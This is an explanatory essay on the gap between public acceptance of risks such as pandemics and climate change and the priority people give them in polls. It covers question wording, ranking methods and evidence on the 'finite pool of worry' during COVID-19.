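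Acceptance in 2025 was about the same as in August 2014, when 52% called infectious disease a major threat. Pew surveyed people by telephone in 2014 and through an online panel in 2025, but this probably matters little, because the two methods gave similar results in March 2020 (79% by telephone and 76% online). The pandemic killed more than a million Americans, yet it seems to have had little lasting effect on this measure. If Ebola made the 2014 figure unusually high, acceptance could still have risen modestly from its usual level.

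The same thing happened in most other rich countries. Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* (2025) reports that 55% of Germans called infectious disease a major threat in 2020, 49% in 2022 and 28% in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025 the share calling it a minor threat rose from 42% to 65%, while the share calling it no threat stayed below 10%, so few Germans had decided that disease was harmless. The share calling it a major threat also fell in Britain, from 74% in 2020 to 48% in 2025, and in Greece, from 82% to 52% in only three years.

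Japan and South Korea were exceptions. Seventy-nine percent of Japanese adults and 76% of South Koreans still called infectious disease a major threat in 2025, down from nearly 90% in both countries in 2020. Concern was higher in middle-income countries, with a median of 85%, than in high-income ones, with a median of 53%. People in countries with weaker health systems may have more to fear from an outbreak, or may live with infectious diseases that rich countries have mostly eliminated. Pew has no earlier figures for these middle-income countries, so we can't tell whether concern there has fallen too.

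### Panic and neglect

Public health writers call the usual response to epidemics a cycle of panic and neglect. An outbreak frightens the public, and governments quickly find money for vaccines, tests and hospital equipment. Much of it is emergency funding, which runs out. Once the outbreak ends, the laboratories and surveillance systems that would help with the next one have to compete for money in ordinary budgets. They compete badly because voters can't see a prevented epidemic the way they can see a new road. Cuts go unnoticed until another outbreak begins, and governments again have to buy in a hurry what they could have prepared in advance.

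Wlezien's model helps to explain the public's part in this, because between pandemics things are going well. Ruth may care as much about pandemics in 2026 as she did in 2020, but nobody around her is ill, her children are in school, and Gallup asks about the most important problem facing the country "today", so "a pandemic" would be an odd answer. Her giving a different answer isn't evidence that she would oppose spending money to prepare for one, and the neglect comes from how governments respond to such answers.

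In the United States, funding for preparedness did not match the scale of the pandemic. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years to develop vaccines, treatments and tests faster and detect new diseases earlier. Congress never passed the long-term funding the plan required. In August 2025, under President Trump, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop vaccines using mRNA, the technology used in the first COVID-19 vaccines Americans received.

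Governments made more progress on an international agreement, though without the United States. In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing pandemics and sharing the means to fight them. They postponed one of the hardest disputes, over poorer countries' demand for a guaranteed share of the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from the pathogen samples these countries provide. Negotiators left the rules for this exchange to a separate annex, which countries had to agree on before they could begin signing the treaty. The treaty needs 60 ratifications to take effect. In January 2025 President Trump had ordered the United States to stop negotiating the agreement and leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

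In March 2020, as the pandemic began, 86% of Americans, including 79% of Republicans, told Pew that it was very important to work with other countries on infectious disease. This support did not prevent the US withdrawal from the WHO. People may have changed their minds about the WHO during the pandemic, or they may have still favoured cooperation without basing their votes on it.

Fading public attention is only part of the explanation. Republicans and Democrats came to disagree bitterly about vaccines and restrictions, and members of Congress who had already approved trillions of dollars in pandemic relief had other reasons to resist a new programme. Officials can also prepare for a pandemic without public pressure. Diplomats completed the main text of the Pandemic Agreement when hardly any Americans were naming disease as a top problem. But without that pressure, officials have less protection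 when someone proposes a cut.

### What climate change lacks

A risk can go from the margins to the top of the public's list of priorities within weeks, as COVID-19 did, but being alarming is not enough. Ebola was alarming too, but it disrupted ordinary American life less than COVID-19 did. Climate change has so far been more like Ebola, because a flood or wildfire can be catastrophic for one county while people in the next state go to work as usual. The Glasgow climate summit briefly made the environment the British public's top concern, but the effect faded soon after the summit ended.

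A threat can remain a public priority for years if the emergency continues. AIDS was the most common answer every time Gallup asked about urgent health problems between 1987 and 1999, named by 29% to 62% of respondents. It lost first place in 2000, when 18% named it, a few years after new drug combinations had sharply reduced deaths in the United States. These figures suggest that the public does not inevitably tire of a threat that continues to kill people nearby, but they do not show that AIDS would have ranked as highly against the economy, because the question covered only health problems.

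Climate change might eventually produce a long emergency of that kind. So far, acceptance of it has been steadier than acceptance of infectious disease, but it has never become a priority in the United States as the pandemic did in April 2020. Even in the summer of 2020, as COVID-19 spread around the world, 70% of people across 14 countries called climate change a major threat and 69% said the same of infectious disease (Courthouse News, 2020). Five years later, the figures in the United States were also nearly equal, at 51% for climate change and 50% for infectious disease, and almost nobody named either as the country's most important problem.

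## How much of the gap comes from the way the question is asked?

Some of the gap between acceptance and priority comes from how the two kinds of question count people. Imagine 100 people, 90 of whom think a risk is serious but rank it third, behind the cost of living and healthcare. A pollster who asks them to rate the risk will report that 90% consider it serious. Now suppose the pollster asks them to name the most important problem, and 60 of them name one problem while 40 name two. The pollster will report that 0% named the risk. Those numbers match the average of about 1.4 answers per person that Gallup recorded for this question in the autumn of 2026.

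Now suppose that ten of the 90 become more concerned and move the risk up to second place. Four of them give a second answer, so 4% of respondents name the risk in the open question. The other six have changed their minds just as much, but they give only one answer and so aren't counted. The rating doesn't change, since all ten already called the risk serious. If all 90 moved the risk up to second place, the share naming it in the open question would rise from 0% to 36%.

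British polls give an idea of how many people have a problem in mind but don't put it first, because Ipsos asks for the most important issue and then for other issues. In Ipsos MORI's *Issues Index January 2020* (2020), 1% of adults called education the most important issue, but 18% named it in either answer. Counting both answers raised the environment's score from 9% to 23% in the same poll, and from 7% to 16% in Ipsos MORI's *Issues Index January 2022* (2022). The further answers roughly doubled the environment's score, or a little more, but fewer than half the public named it even in Ipsos MORI's *Issues Index November 2021* (2021), during the Glasgow summit.

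### Rewording the open question

Gallup's question also limits respondents to their own country and the present. Someone who thinks global warming will be the world's worst problem in 2050 can still correctly answer "the economy". *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) used three experiments to test how much these limits matter. The experiments ran in the autumn of 2009, when the United States was recovering from a financial crisis and the economy dominated answers to the usual question.

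The first experiment drew on a group of adults who answered monthly online surveys in return for a free laptop. Interviewers had recruited them by visiting randomly selected homes and signing up one adult from each. The researchers randomly assigned 906 of them to one of four questions and counted the first problem each person named.

| Problem the question asked for | Economy or unemployment | Environment or global warming |
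|---|---|---|
| Most important, facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important, facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important, facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious, facing the world in the future "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% |

The second experiment was a telephone survey of 1,005 adults. Half heard the traditional question first, and half heard the last of the four questions first. The share naming the environment rose from 2% with the traditional question to 21% with the other, while the share naming the economy fell from 54% to 16%.

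Several words had changed at once, so Yeager and colleagues ran a third experiment to separate their effects. They gave one of 12 versions of the question to each of 3,486 members of an online panel. Only 2.1% of the people invited took part, so the sample is a poor guide to exact national percentages. But the researchers assigned the versions at random, and the effects were about the same size as in the two better samples. The table shows the share who named the environment or global warming.

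| Scope of the question | "Most important" | "Most serious" |
|---|---|---|
| Country, today | 1% | 1% |
| Country, in the future | 4% | 3% |
| Country, in the future, if nothing is done | 8% | 5% |
| World, today | 6% | 6% |
| World, in the future | 19% | 16% |
| World, in the future, if nothing is done | 21% | 21% |

Yeager and colleagues reported how each wording change affected the odds, which are the number of people who named the environment divided by the number who did not. Asking about the world multiplied the odds by 4.4, asking about the future by 3.2, and adding "if nothing is done to stop it" by 1.4. Replacing "important" with "serious" made no significant difference. Together, the three effective changes multiply the odds by about 20, enough to turn 1% into roughly 17%.

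The researchers had added the phrase about nothing being done because some people might leave a serious problem out of a forecast if they expected society to solve it. The phrase made a large difference in the first experiment but added only about two percentage points in the third, where the researchers could isolate its effect. Confidence that someone will stop global warming therefore seems to explain little of its low score. Limiting the question to one country and to the present explains much more. Gallup's *Global Priorities*, which used a question about the respondent's own country, fits this explanation. Across 107 countries, the median share naming the environment and climate change was 3%, the same as for health.

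In the first two experiments, no version of the question led more than 1% of respondents to name disease or AIDS, even though a swine flu pandemic was under way at the time. Asking about the world's future evidently increases mentions only of risks that people already associate with it. Yeager and colleagues had no category for AI in 2009, so their results can't show whether AI would be one of those risks.

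The new wording also changes what people are asked to judge. Ruth could say that global warming will be the world's most serious problem if nobody stops it, and still want her government to deal with rent first. Yeager and colleagues addressed this in the telephone survey by asking how much effort the federal government should put into serious future problems. Seventy-six percent wanted "a great deal" or "a lot". Stanford University concluded that Americans want the government to address long-term threats as well as immediate ones. But the question mentioned no cost and no competing use for the effort, so asking for a lot of effort was almost as easy as rating a problem important.

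Among people who heard the future question first, 24% of those who wanted the government to put a lot of effort into future problems named the environment, compared with 11% of those who wanted less effort. About one in six of the whole group both named the environment and wanted a lot of effort. That is far more than the 2% who named it in answer to the traditional question, but it is still a minority. Yeager and colleagues recommended asking the new question alongside the traditional one, which they did not call flawed.

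### When other problems change the answer

Wlezien argued in 2005 that the question mixes how much people care about an issue with how badly things are going. This criticism applies however a pollster words the question. He tried to estimate how much of the change in answers to Gallup's question between 1973 and 2000 came from changing conditions. Leading economic indicators and Americans' dislike of Russia together accounted for about 73% of the variation in mentions of the economy and just under 60% of the variation in mentions of foreign affairs.

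The same two measures accounted for about 68% of the variation in mentions of all other problems, though neither is directly related to crime, schools or pollution. When the economy got worse, mentions of other problems fell by almost as much as mentions of the economy rose. Mentions of climate change could therefore fall simply because petrol became expensive.

Changes in how much people care can explain only part of the remaining variation, which also includes sampling error and changes in conditions that Wlezien did not measure. His estimates cover 28 years and describe how answers rise and fall, but they don't directly explain why one problem stays near 1% for years, as climate change has in the United States even when the economy was doing well.

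Asking people to name an "issue" instead of a "problem" helps very little, although Jennings and Wlezien judged from British data that asking about issues might measure importance slightly better.

Survey researchers also ask whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount in a given area. A person can say "too little" about schools without thinking that schools are the country's main problem. In American and British data, Jennings and Wlezien (2015) found that these spending preferences measured something very different from answers to the open question about the most important problem. Researchers who relied on the open question substantially underestimated how closely policy followed public opinion. A low score on that question is therefore weak evidence that people would oppose spending money on a problem.

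### Why so much is important on a rating

Importance ratings have the opposite fault, since respondents can call as many issues "extremely important" as they like. In Gallup's October 2026 ratings, 29% of voters gave that answer for climate change, the lowest share for any of the 11 issues. UA.News reported the scores of four others, including 40% for immigration, and the remaining six must each have scored at least 29%. The percentages therefore add up to at least 390, which means the average voter called at least about four issues "extremely important".

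People also use the scale differently. One voter might call an issue extremely important because it would change her vote, and another only because she thinks it is a worthy cause. Saad noted higher ratings among Democrats, who may have been more worried about the country under a Republican president or more willing to choose the top of the scale, but we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

The problem remains even when the scale has milder options. Wlezien noted that asking people to choose among "very important", "somewhat important", "slightly important" and "not important at all" gave almost no basis for telling issues apart.

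### Questions that force a choice

Researchers can avoid both faults by making people choose between problems and recording more than their top choice. The simplest way is a full ranking, but few people can put 20 issues in a sensible order. A point allocation gives each person a fixed number of points, usually 100, to divide among issues. With her weights from the earlier example, Ruth would give 45 points to healthcare, 30 to climate change and 25 to the cost of living. The pollster would learn that climate change matters to her even in a month when she names the cost of living as the top problem. But she might also move points to whatever was going badly that week, and the allocation would then have the same fault as the open question.

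Another method breaks a ranking into small choices. Lauderdale and Blumenau (2023), in *Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems*, showed people in the United States and Britain two problems at a time from a set of 41. They randomly varied whether people were asked which problem was worse, which was a worse problem in the country, or which the government should give higher priority.

They analysed the choices with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each problem a score and makes the chance that it wins a comparison depend on the difference between the two scores:

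probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of problems A and B. If the scores are equal, each problem has an even chance of winning. If A leads by one point, its chance is about 73%. A problem that everyone ranked third out of 41 would win 38 of its 40 comparisons and so have a high score, but it could get 0% on Gallup's open question.

Lauderdale and Blumenau could also use the three versions of the question to separate different reasons for giving a problem low priority. They assumed that the harm a problem does to society is the number of times it occurs multiplied by the average harm each time. A murder is much worse than one household's experience of inflation, but inflation can be the greater social problem because it affects almost everyone. By the same reasoning, someone could think a pandemic worse than nearly anything else on the list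 and still give it low priority in a year without one. A person might also agree that a problem is severe but give it low priority because they doubt that the government can fix it.

In both countries, people on the left and right largely agreed about which problems were worse for the individuals affected. American liberals and conservatives disagreed much more about which were worse for the country and which the government should address, and their rankings of the 41 problems were only weakly related. British respondents differed much less. Lauderdale and Blumenau thought disagreement about how common the problems were probably explained much of the American pattern.

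Conjoint experiments force people to choose between whole packages. A researcher might show Ruth two invented candidates, one who would cut emissions but end help with rent and one who would keep the help but not cut emissions, and ask which she would vote for. By varying the policies at random across many voters, the researcher can estimate how much each policy changes a candidate's support on average. But opposing effects can cancel out in that average. If an emissions law makes half of voters 20 points more likely to choose a candidate and the other half 20 points less likely, its average effect is zero even though every voter cares about it.

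### Which answers predict votes

Political scientists have no universally accepted way to measure how important an issue is to voters, but they can check a measure against what voters do. Suppose a candidate opposes a climate law. If importance ratings are valid, she should lose more support among the law's supporters who call climate change extremely important than among its other supporters. A loss of 20 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second would show that the rating contained useful information, while a loss of 10 in both would show that it didn't.

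Niemi and Bartels found no such difference in the American surveys of 1979 and 1980. Glasgow (1999) later tried to improve models of voting with survey questions about salience, but most of the questions did not help. One reason may be that some voters find it harder than others to learn where candidates stand. A voter who cares about climate change but doesn't know either candidate's position can't vote on it. Another may be that many Democrats who care about the climate would vote for a Democrat anyway, so their concern makes no visible difference to their vote.

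Answers to the open question have not been much better at explaining policy. Wlezien examined whether Congress and the president followed public opinion on defence spending more closely in years when more people named defence as a problem. Spending followed public preferences between 1973 and 1994, but adding the most-important-problem answers to the model made it perform slightly worse. When he removed the variation due to the economy and dislike of Russia, the expected pattern appeared but fell just short of statistical significance. The study covered one policy area over about two decades, so it can't rule out an effect elsewhere.

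People seem to report their own priorities badly, so Wlezien suggested inferring importance from their behaviour. By that measure, the economy matters to voters most consistently. The conjoint experiment also infers importance from people's choices, but its invented candidates have clear positions, while voters in a real election may never hear where the candidates stand.

### The part of the gap that remains

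Choosing from a list barely raised the score for climate change in the Yale and George Mason survey, where 1% of voters picked global warming as their most important issue. This suggests the low score doesn't come only from asking people to recall a problem unprompted. Allowing more than one choice makes a larger difference. In Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues*, 14.5% of Americans included climate change among their three choices in 2026, compared with 45% for the economy and 38.6% for inflation. Only 3% chose COVID-19, although the list also had a separate entry for other pandemic threats, which may have drawn some of the same people.

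The 14.5% figure could still be somewhat low, because the list included the economy, jobs and inflation separately, so a respondent short of money could use all three choices on closely related problems. Even a generous correction would leave the figure far below the 66% of Americans who are at least somewhat worried about climate change.

The open-ended question therefore makes concern about climate change look much smaller than it is. Perhaps one American in seven puts it among the top three problems, and in 2009 between a fifth and a quarter named it as the most serious future threat to the world. A large gap remains, because most people who accept the risk put several other problems ahead of it. Outside an emergency, nearly all of the gap remains for pandemics, because few people have chosen disease even when given a list or asked about the future.

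## Does worry about one threat reduce worry about another?

Better survey questions narrow the gap between acceptance and priority but don't close it. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis could explain part of the remaining gap. If it is right, Ruth worries little about the climate because rent and groceries have used up most of her capacity to worry, not because she is complacent. Researchers could test the idea during the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave almost everyone a large new worry within weeks. In most of their surveys, concern about climate change fell only slightly or not at all. The teams that also measured attention to climate change found that it had fallen.

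### Weber and the Argentine farmers

Climate researchers usually cite the version of the hypothesis that the psychologist Elke Weber set out in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She credited Linville and Fischer (1991) with the underlying observation that as people become more worried about one kind of risk, they become less concerned about others.

Her evidence on climate came from a study she had published with Hansen and Marx in 2004. They asked farmers in Argentina to decide which crops to grow, and how to grow them, in two imagined seasons. In the second season the farmers also received a forecast of La Niña, a Pacific weather pattern that would bring them poor growing conditions. Each time, the farmers rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices at harvest.

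After the forecast, farmers worried more about the climate, as the researchers expected, but less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Within each season, farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. These negative correlations are striking because some people worry more than others about everything, which alone would make the correlations positive.

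However, the farmers may have been judging which danger was relevant to their decision rather than running out of worry. A forecast of bad weather gave them a good reason to think that politics mattered less to that year's crop. Weber doesn't mention a comparison group that repeated the exercise without a forecast, so some of the fall in their worry about politics could have come from answering the same questions twice.

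Weber's other example was that Americans seemed to worry less about environmental damage and civil liberties as they worried more about terrorism after September 11, 2001. She offered this as an illustration and did not test it.

### Experience, description and worry

Weber also offered an explanation for why climate change would attract less worry than competing threats. She argued that people take precautions when they feel afraid, and that knowing about a danger often isn't enough. Fear is quick and automatic, while analysis is slow and takes effort. When they conflict, fear usually guides behavior, which is why someone with a phobia can know that it is irrational and still be unable to overcome it. Analysis points to a serious danger from global warming, but people don't feel afraid of it.

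She argued that personal experience produces fear more effectively than statistics do. She cited an experiment in which people chose between two decks of cards and then drew one card for real money. Every card in the first deck paid $9. The second deck had 45 cards that paid $10 and 5 that paid nothing, so its average card was also worth $9. Some participants learned what was in the decks by drawing as many practice cards as they liked, and only 24% of them chose the certain $9. Others saw pie charts of the contents, and 72% of them chose it. The small chance of getting nothing deterred people who had seen the charts much more than people who had sampled the cards.

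The same thing happened with an unlikely good outcome. Given a choice between a certain $1 and a 10% chance of winning $10, 68% of those who had sampled the cards took the certain dollar, compared with 40% of those who had seen the charts. People who learn from experience seem to give too little weight to rare events, whether good or bad.

Weber's explanation was that people keep updating their impression of a risk and give recent events the most weight. In a town that floods once every 20 years, for example, the true risk is 5% a year. Suppose a resident moves her estimate one-fifth of the way toward 100% after a year with a flood, and one-fifth of the way toward 0% after a year without one. Just after a flood, her estimate jumps to about 20%, four times the true risk. After seven dry years it has dropped to about 4%, and it keeps falling until the next flood. She is too frightened for a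 few years after each flood and too relaxed most of the time, much like the public in the cycle of panic and neglect over pandemics.

Parents and doctors can disagree about vaccines for the same reason. A parent who reads that one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a vaccination may picture the seizure, while a doctor remembers thousands of children who were fine. Like the parent, most people learn about climate change from statistics, but these describe gradual and distant changes that are hard to picture. Weber noted that people may also feel they could escape a gradual change, for example by moving somewhere cooler, and people dread hazards less when they believe they can control them.

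Weber supported making the consequences of global warming more vivid, but warned that the extra worry this caused might reduce worry about other risks. She advised climate scientists and policymakers to consider all the risks they wanted the public to keep in mind.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Suppose Ruth can manage ten units of worry. If rent takes five and the climate two, she can add three units of worry about a pandemic without worrying less about anything else. If rent takes seven and the climate still takes two, she has only one unit free, so she has to reduce her other worries by two units. She might worry less about the climate, but she might also worry less about rent.

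The hypothesis is hard to refute. If a new threat arrives and climate worry doesn't fall, a defender can reply that people still had capacity for more worry, or that some lesser worry fell instead. A good test therefore needs a threat large enough to use up that capacity, and questions about many worries at once. It also has to compare individuals, because a fall in the national average could have some other cause. If worry about COVID-19 reduced worry about the climate, the people who became most worried about the virus should generally show the largest fall in climate worry.

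There are two rival hypotheses. According to the finite pool of attention, a new threat takes over what people read, talk and think about, but they remain just as worried about the old threat when someone brings it up. According to affect generalization, worry spreads from one threat to another, so a person frightened by a virus also becomes more afraid of climate change. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for climate change when a large new threat arrives.

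| Hypothesis | Worry about climate | Attention to climate | Support for climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite pool of worry | Falls | Probably falls | Falls, if worry drives support |
| Finite pool of attention | Stays the same | Falls | Stays the same, unless support needs constant attention |
| Affect generalization | Rises | No clear prediction | Rises, if worry drives support |

The predictions about policy depend on Weber's claim that worry leads to protective action. A voter who supports a carbon tax because an economist convinced her that it works could keep supporting it even if other crises made her worry less about climate change.

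### The 2008 recession and other shocks

Before COVID-19, the 2008 recession was the main evidence for the hypothesis outside the laboratory. Whitmarsh (2011) concluded that the recession had displaced concern about climate change in Britain, and that people expressed this as doubt that the problem was real or severe. Several researchers, including Scruggs and Benegal (2012), blamed the recession for falling concern. *Moral Bandwidth and Environmental Concerns in the Time of COVID* (Berazneva, Graeber and colleagues, 2023) cites Kahn and Kotchen's (2011) finding that, in the United States, fewer people believed in global warming or supported policies against it where local unemployment was higher.

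But a recession also leaves people with less money, and someone who has just lost a job has a practical reason to oppose a policy that might raise her bills. She may even find it more comfortable to doubt the science than to say she can't afford to act on it. Opinions could therefore follow the economy, as Kahn and Kotchen found, even if people's capacity for worry had no limit.

Party leaders could also have changed public opinion. In the United States, the recession overlapped with a fight over a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but did not pass the Senate. Republican voters who heard their leaders attack the bill had a reason to become more sceptical about climate change, even if they had lost no income. *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* (Climate Policy, 2020) describes an analysis of more than 155,000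 people in 28 European countries that considered right-wing populism as well as economic conditions. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) cites this analysis among the evidence that concern can fall during a recession, so party politics may not be the whole explanation.

The results also depend on what a survey asks. Whitmarsh measured doubt, but people can become less sure of the science and still worry about climate change. Other surveys ask whether the environment or economic growth should come first. Answers will probably shift toward growth in a recession, even if nobody's worry about the environment changes.

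Studies that follow the same individuals through a downturn give the hypothesis less support. Beiser-McGrath (2022) reports in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* that such studies have typically found no decline in concern about the climate. He suspected that the downturns had been too mild to change anyone's priorities.

Disasters provide some evidence that is harder to attribute to household budgets or party leaders. Gregersen and colleagues report that after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, greater anxiety about nuclear accidents coincided with less anxiety about global warming and even about chemical additives in food. This is consistent with people having a finite pool of worry. But the disaster might also have changed how people used the rating scale, since a food additive seems minor compared with a damaged reactor.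 *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of the causes of stress among young people, cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts, but describes the evidence for the finite pool hypothesis as mixed.

### Climate concern during COVID-19

The pandemic was a better test than the recession because it was sudden, frightened people almost everywhere, and had nothing to do with climate policy. Several research teams had also surveyed people about climate change shortly before the pandemic and could survey the same people again.

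Two studies of Britain covered much of the same period and appear to reach opposite conclusions. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues re-interviewed 1,858 British residents in June 2020, 14 months after first questioning them. On three of four measures, people's views of how serious climate change was had not changed significantly. The fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary). People had also become slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

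Britain had been under a relatively strict lockdown for three months when Evensen and colleagues asked people whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the country's future. In their sample, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world as a whole, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

Beiser-McGrath compared answers from members of another British panel in November 2019 and June 2020. The share naming climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point. On a scale from 0 (full priority for economic growth) to 10 (full priority for the environment), the average answer moved about a quarter of a point toward growth.

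Both results can be right, because Evensen and colleagues asked how serious climate change was, while Beiser-McGrath asked where it ranked. The British public seems to have accepted the risk as fully as before but given it a slightly lower priority.

Neither study asked people how worried they felt, but Gregersen and colleagues asked the same 7,998 Norwegians "How worried are you about climate change?" in January 2020, before the virus had reached Norway, and again a year later. Worry fell by roughly a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, mostly among people born before 1980.

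Comparing individuals weakens this apparent support for a finite pool of worry. In January 2021, 2,065 of the Norwegians also said how worried they were that they or a family member would catch the virus. Hardly anyone could have had that worry a year earlier, so their answers are a fair measure of how much worry the virus had added. Climate worry had not fallen more among people who were more worried about infection. Younger people were about as worried about infection as most older people, but their climate worry did not fall significantly.

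However, Norway had relatively few cases, and worry about catching the virus was fairly low, so it may have been too small to displace other worries. Gregersen and colleagues also suggested that a year of bad news could have left people numb. The questions covered only infection, so someone who feared losing her business but not falling ill would have seemed untroubled by the pandemic.

Spain had a much more severe first wave. In *Climate concern and policy acceptance before and after COVID-19*, Drews, Savin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,172 Spaniards before and after it. Average concern about the climate fell, but acceptance of most climate policies rose. If worry drove support for these policies, acceptance should have fallen too. Bad experiences with the virus made no difference to concern or acceptance. Economic losses mattered little, although people who became unemployed were less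 accepting of some policies.

Other things probably affected policy support in Spain more than worry did. People who approved of how the government had handled the pandemic were more accepting of climate policies, as were those who believed climate change had contributed to the outbreak. Pandemic restrictions such as the nationwide closure of restaurants may also have made a carbon tax seem modest by comparison, though this is only a guess.

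### A speech in the middle of a survey

All these studies compared two dates several months or more apart, and much else happened in between. Britain, for example, had large climate protests and legally committed to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. These events might have raised concern enough to offset any drop caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues found no sign that people who had heard about such events changed their views more than others, but they could not rule out the possibility.

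Berazneva and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing German survey interviews from the 20 days before and the 20 days after a speech about the pandemic. On the evening of March 18, 2020, Chancellor Angela Merkel told Germans on television that the country had faced no such challenge since the Second World War. The interviews came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large annual survey that was already under way. The researchers drew a trend line through the answers on each side of the speech and measured the jump between the lines at that date. Their method assumes that concern would have followed a smooth path if Merkel had not spoken.

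Concern about the economy and personal finances jumped by 0.18 standard deviations. Concern about climate change also rose, by 0.07 standard deviations, and the margin of error excludes even a small immediate fall. The increase later faded, and the researchers found no jump at the same date in 2018.

The survey also asked about immigration, peace and social cohesion. Concern about these could have fallen before concern about the climate, but it did not fall either. Germans who had recently become more anxious about money seem to have added that worry to the ones they already had.

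The speech was a weaker test of fear of the virus itself, because people's concern about their own health rose by only 0.07 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. The jump in concern about the economy also shrank by more than half when the researchers allowed the trends to curve, though the jump in concern about personal finances remained. A study of a few weeks can't show whether worry fades slowly as people get tired. Berazneva and colleagues did not claim that people's capacity for worry is unlimited. They suggested that Germans might rank the climate so high that other concerns would decline first, or might see it as connected with the pandemic.

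### Does worry spread?

The small rise in Germany fits affect generalization better than a finite pool of worry. *Fear of COVID-19 reinforces climate change beliefs* (Stefkovics and Hortay, 2022) similarly found, in a survey of 28 European countries in autumn 2020, that people who were more afraid of the virus had stronger beliefs about climate change, particularly if they had less education. *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion from two large European surveys. In *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, people with a stronger emotional reaction to the pandemic also rated climate change as more likely to affect them and its consequences as more serious.

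All three studies compared different people, so they can't show that worry about one threat increases worry about another. People who are anxious about everything will report more fear of both the virus and climate change, even if neither fear affects the other. An anxious person could also have a larger pool of worry that is just as full as everyone else's.

Following the same people over time removes this difficulty, because a lifelong tendency to worry can't explain why someone's worry changed between March and June. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) draws on repeated surveys, news articles and tweets from the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. This is some of the strongest evidence against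 the hypothesis, and Weber, the psychologist who had made the hypothesis famous, was one of the co-authors.

*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier presentation of the project, used about 20,000 survey responses, 15,000 of them from people the team followed over time. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. Worry about terrorism also rose with the number of COVID-19 cases.

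Worry about the virus and worry about the climate may be linked because people see the two threats as related, perhaps since both are global and both require them to trust scientists. Sisco and colleagues asked about this and found that perceived similarity explained only part of the link. The result for terrorism is important because a virus has no obvious connection to terrorism, so a general rise in anxiety is a more likely explanation there. These are correlations, though, and something else that made the spring of 2020 frightening, such as losing a job, could have raised all three worries.

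### Why surveys and Twitter give different answers

Attention to climate change, as opposed to worry about it, did fall. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year to February 2020 to 0.064% from March to August 2020. In the later period, 1.5% of tweets contained "covid".

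If COVID-19 had taken 1.5% of all tweets evenly from every other subject, the share about climate change would have fallen only from 0.145% to about 0.143%, far less than it actually did. People must have cut back on tweeting about climate change much more than about most other subjects, unless the total number of tweets more than doubled while the number about climate change stayed the same. Sisco and colleagues also found that attention to unemployment and the economy rose along with attention to COVID-19, so the virus drew attention to related problems while drawing it away from climate change and terrorism.

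Climate tweets also changed in tone. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) used three standard word lists to count expressions of fear, anxiety and other negative emotions. Climate tweets contained fewer of them when COVID-19 was surging, even after the analysis allowed for hurricanes, wildfires, media coverage of climate change and political events such as the 2020 election. The effect was strongest in 2020 and had weakened by 2022. This appears to support the finite pool of worry hypothesis and contradict the surveys.

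The table sets out what the main studies measured.

| Study | People or texts | Measure | Result during COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evensen and colleagues | UK residents, 2019 and 2020 | Seriousness and reality of climate change | Almost no change |
| Evensen and colleagues | UK tweets, 2019 to 2020 | Share containing "climate" | Fell by more than half |
| Beiser-McGrath | UK panel, 2019 and 2020 | Priority of climate and environment | Fell slightly |
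| Gregersen and colleagues | Norwegians, 2020 and 2021 | Worry | Fell slightly, with no link to worry about infection |
| Drews and colleagues | Spaniards, before and after the first wave | Concern and policy acceptance | Concern fell, acceptance of most policies rose |
| Berazneva and colleagues | Germans, spring 2020 | Concern | Rose slightly |
| Stefkovics and Hortay | 28 European countries, autumn 2020 | Climate beliefs | Stronger among people who feared the virus |
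| Sisco and colleagues | US, Italy and China | Worry and attention | Worry did not fall, attention did |
| *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* | Climate tweets during the pandemic | Words expressing fear and anxiety | Fewer when COVID-19 surged |

Surveys and tweets measure different things. In a survey, the interviewer brings up climate change, and respondents only have to say how they feel about it. To tweet about it, people have to think of the subject themselves and choose it over everything else they could write about. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted that people don't necessarily tweet about the things that concern them. Importance ratings differ from Gallup's open question in a similar way, since answers to the open question also depend on what comes to mind.

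The mix of people who tweet about the climate can also change. If ordinary users switched to tweeting about the virus in 2020 while scientists and campaign groups kept posting reports, the average climate tweet would have become calmer without anyone's feelings changing. The surveys avoided this problem by questioning the same people again.

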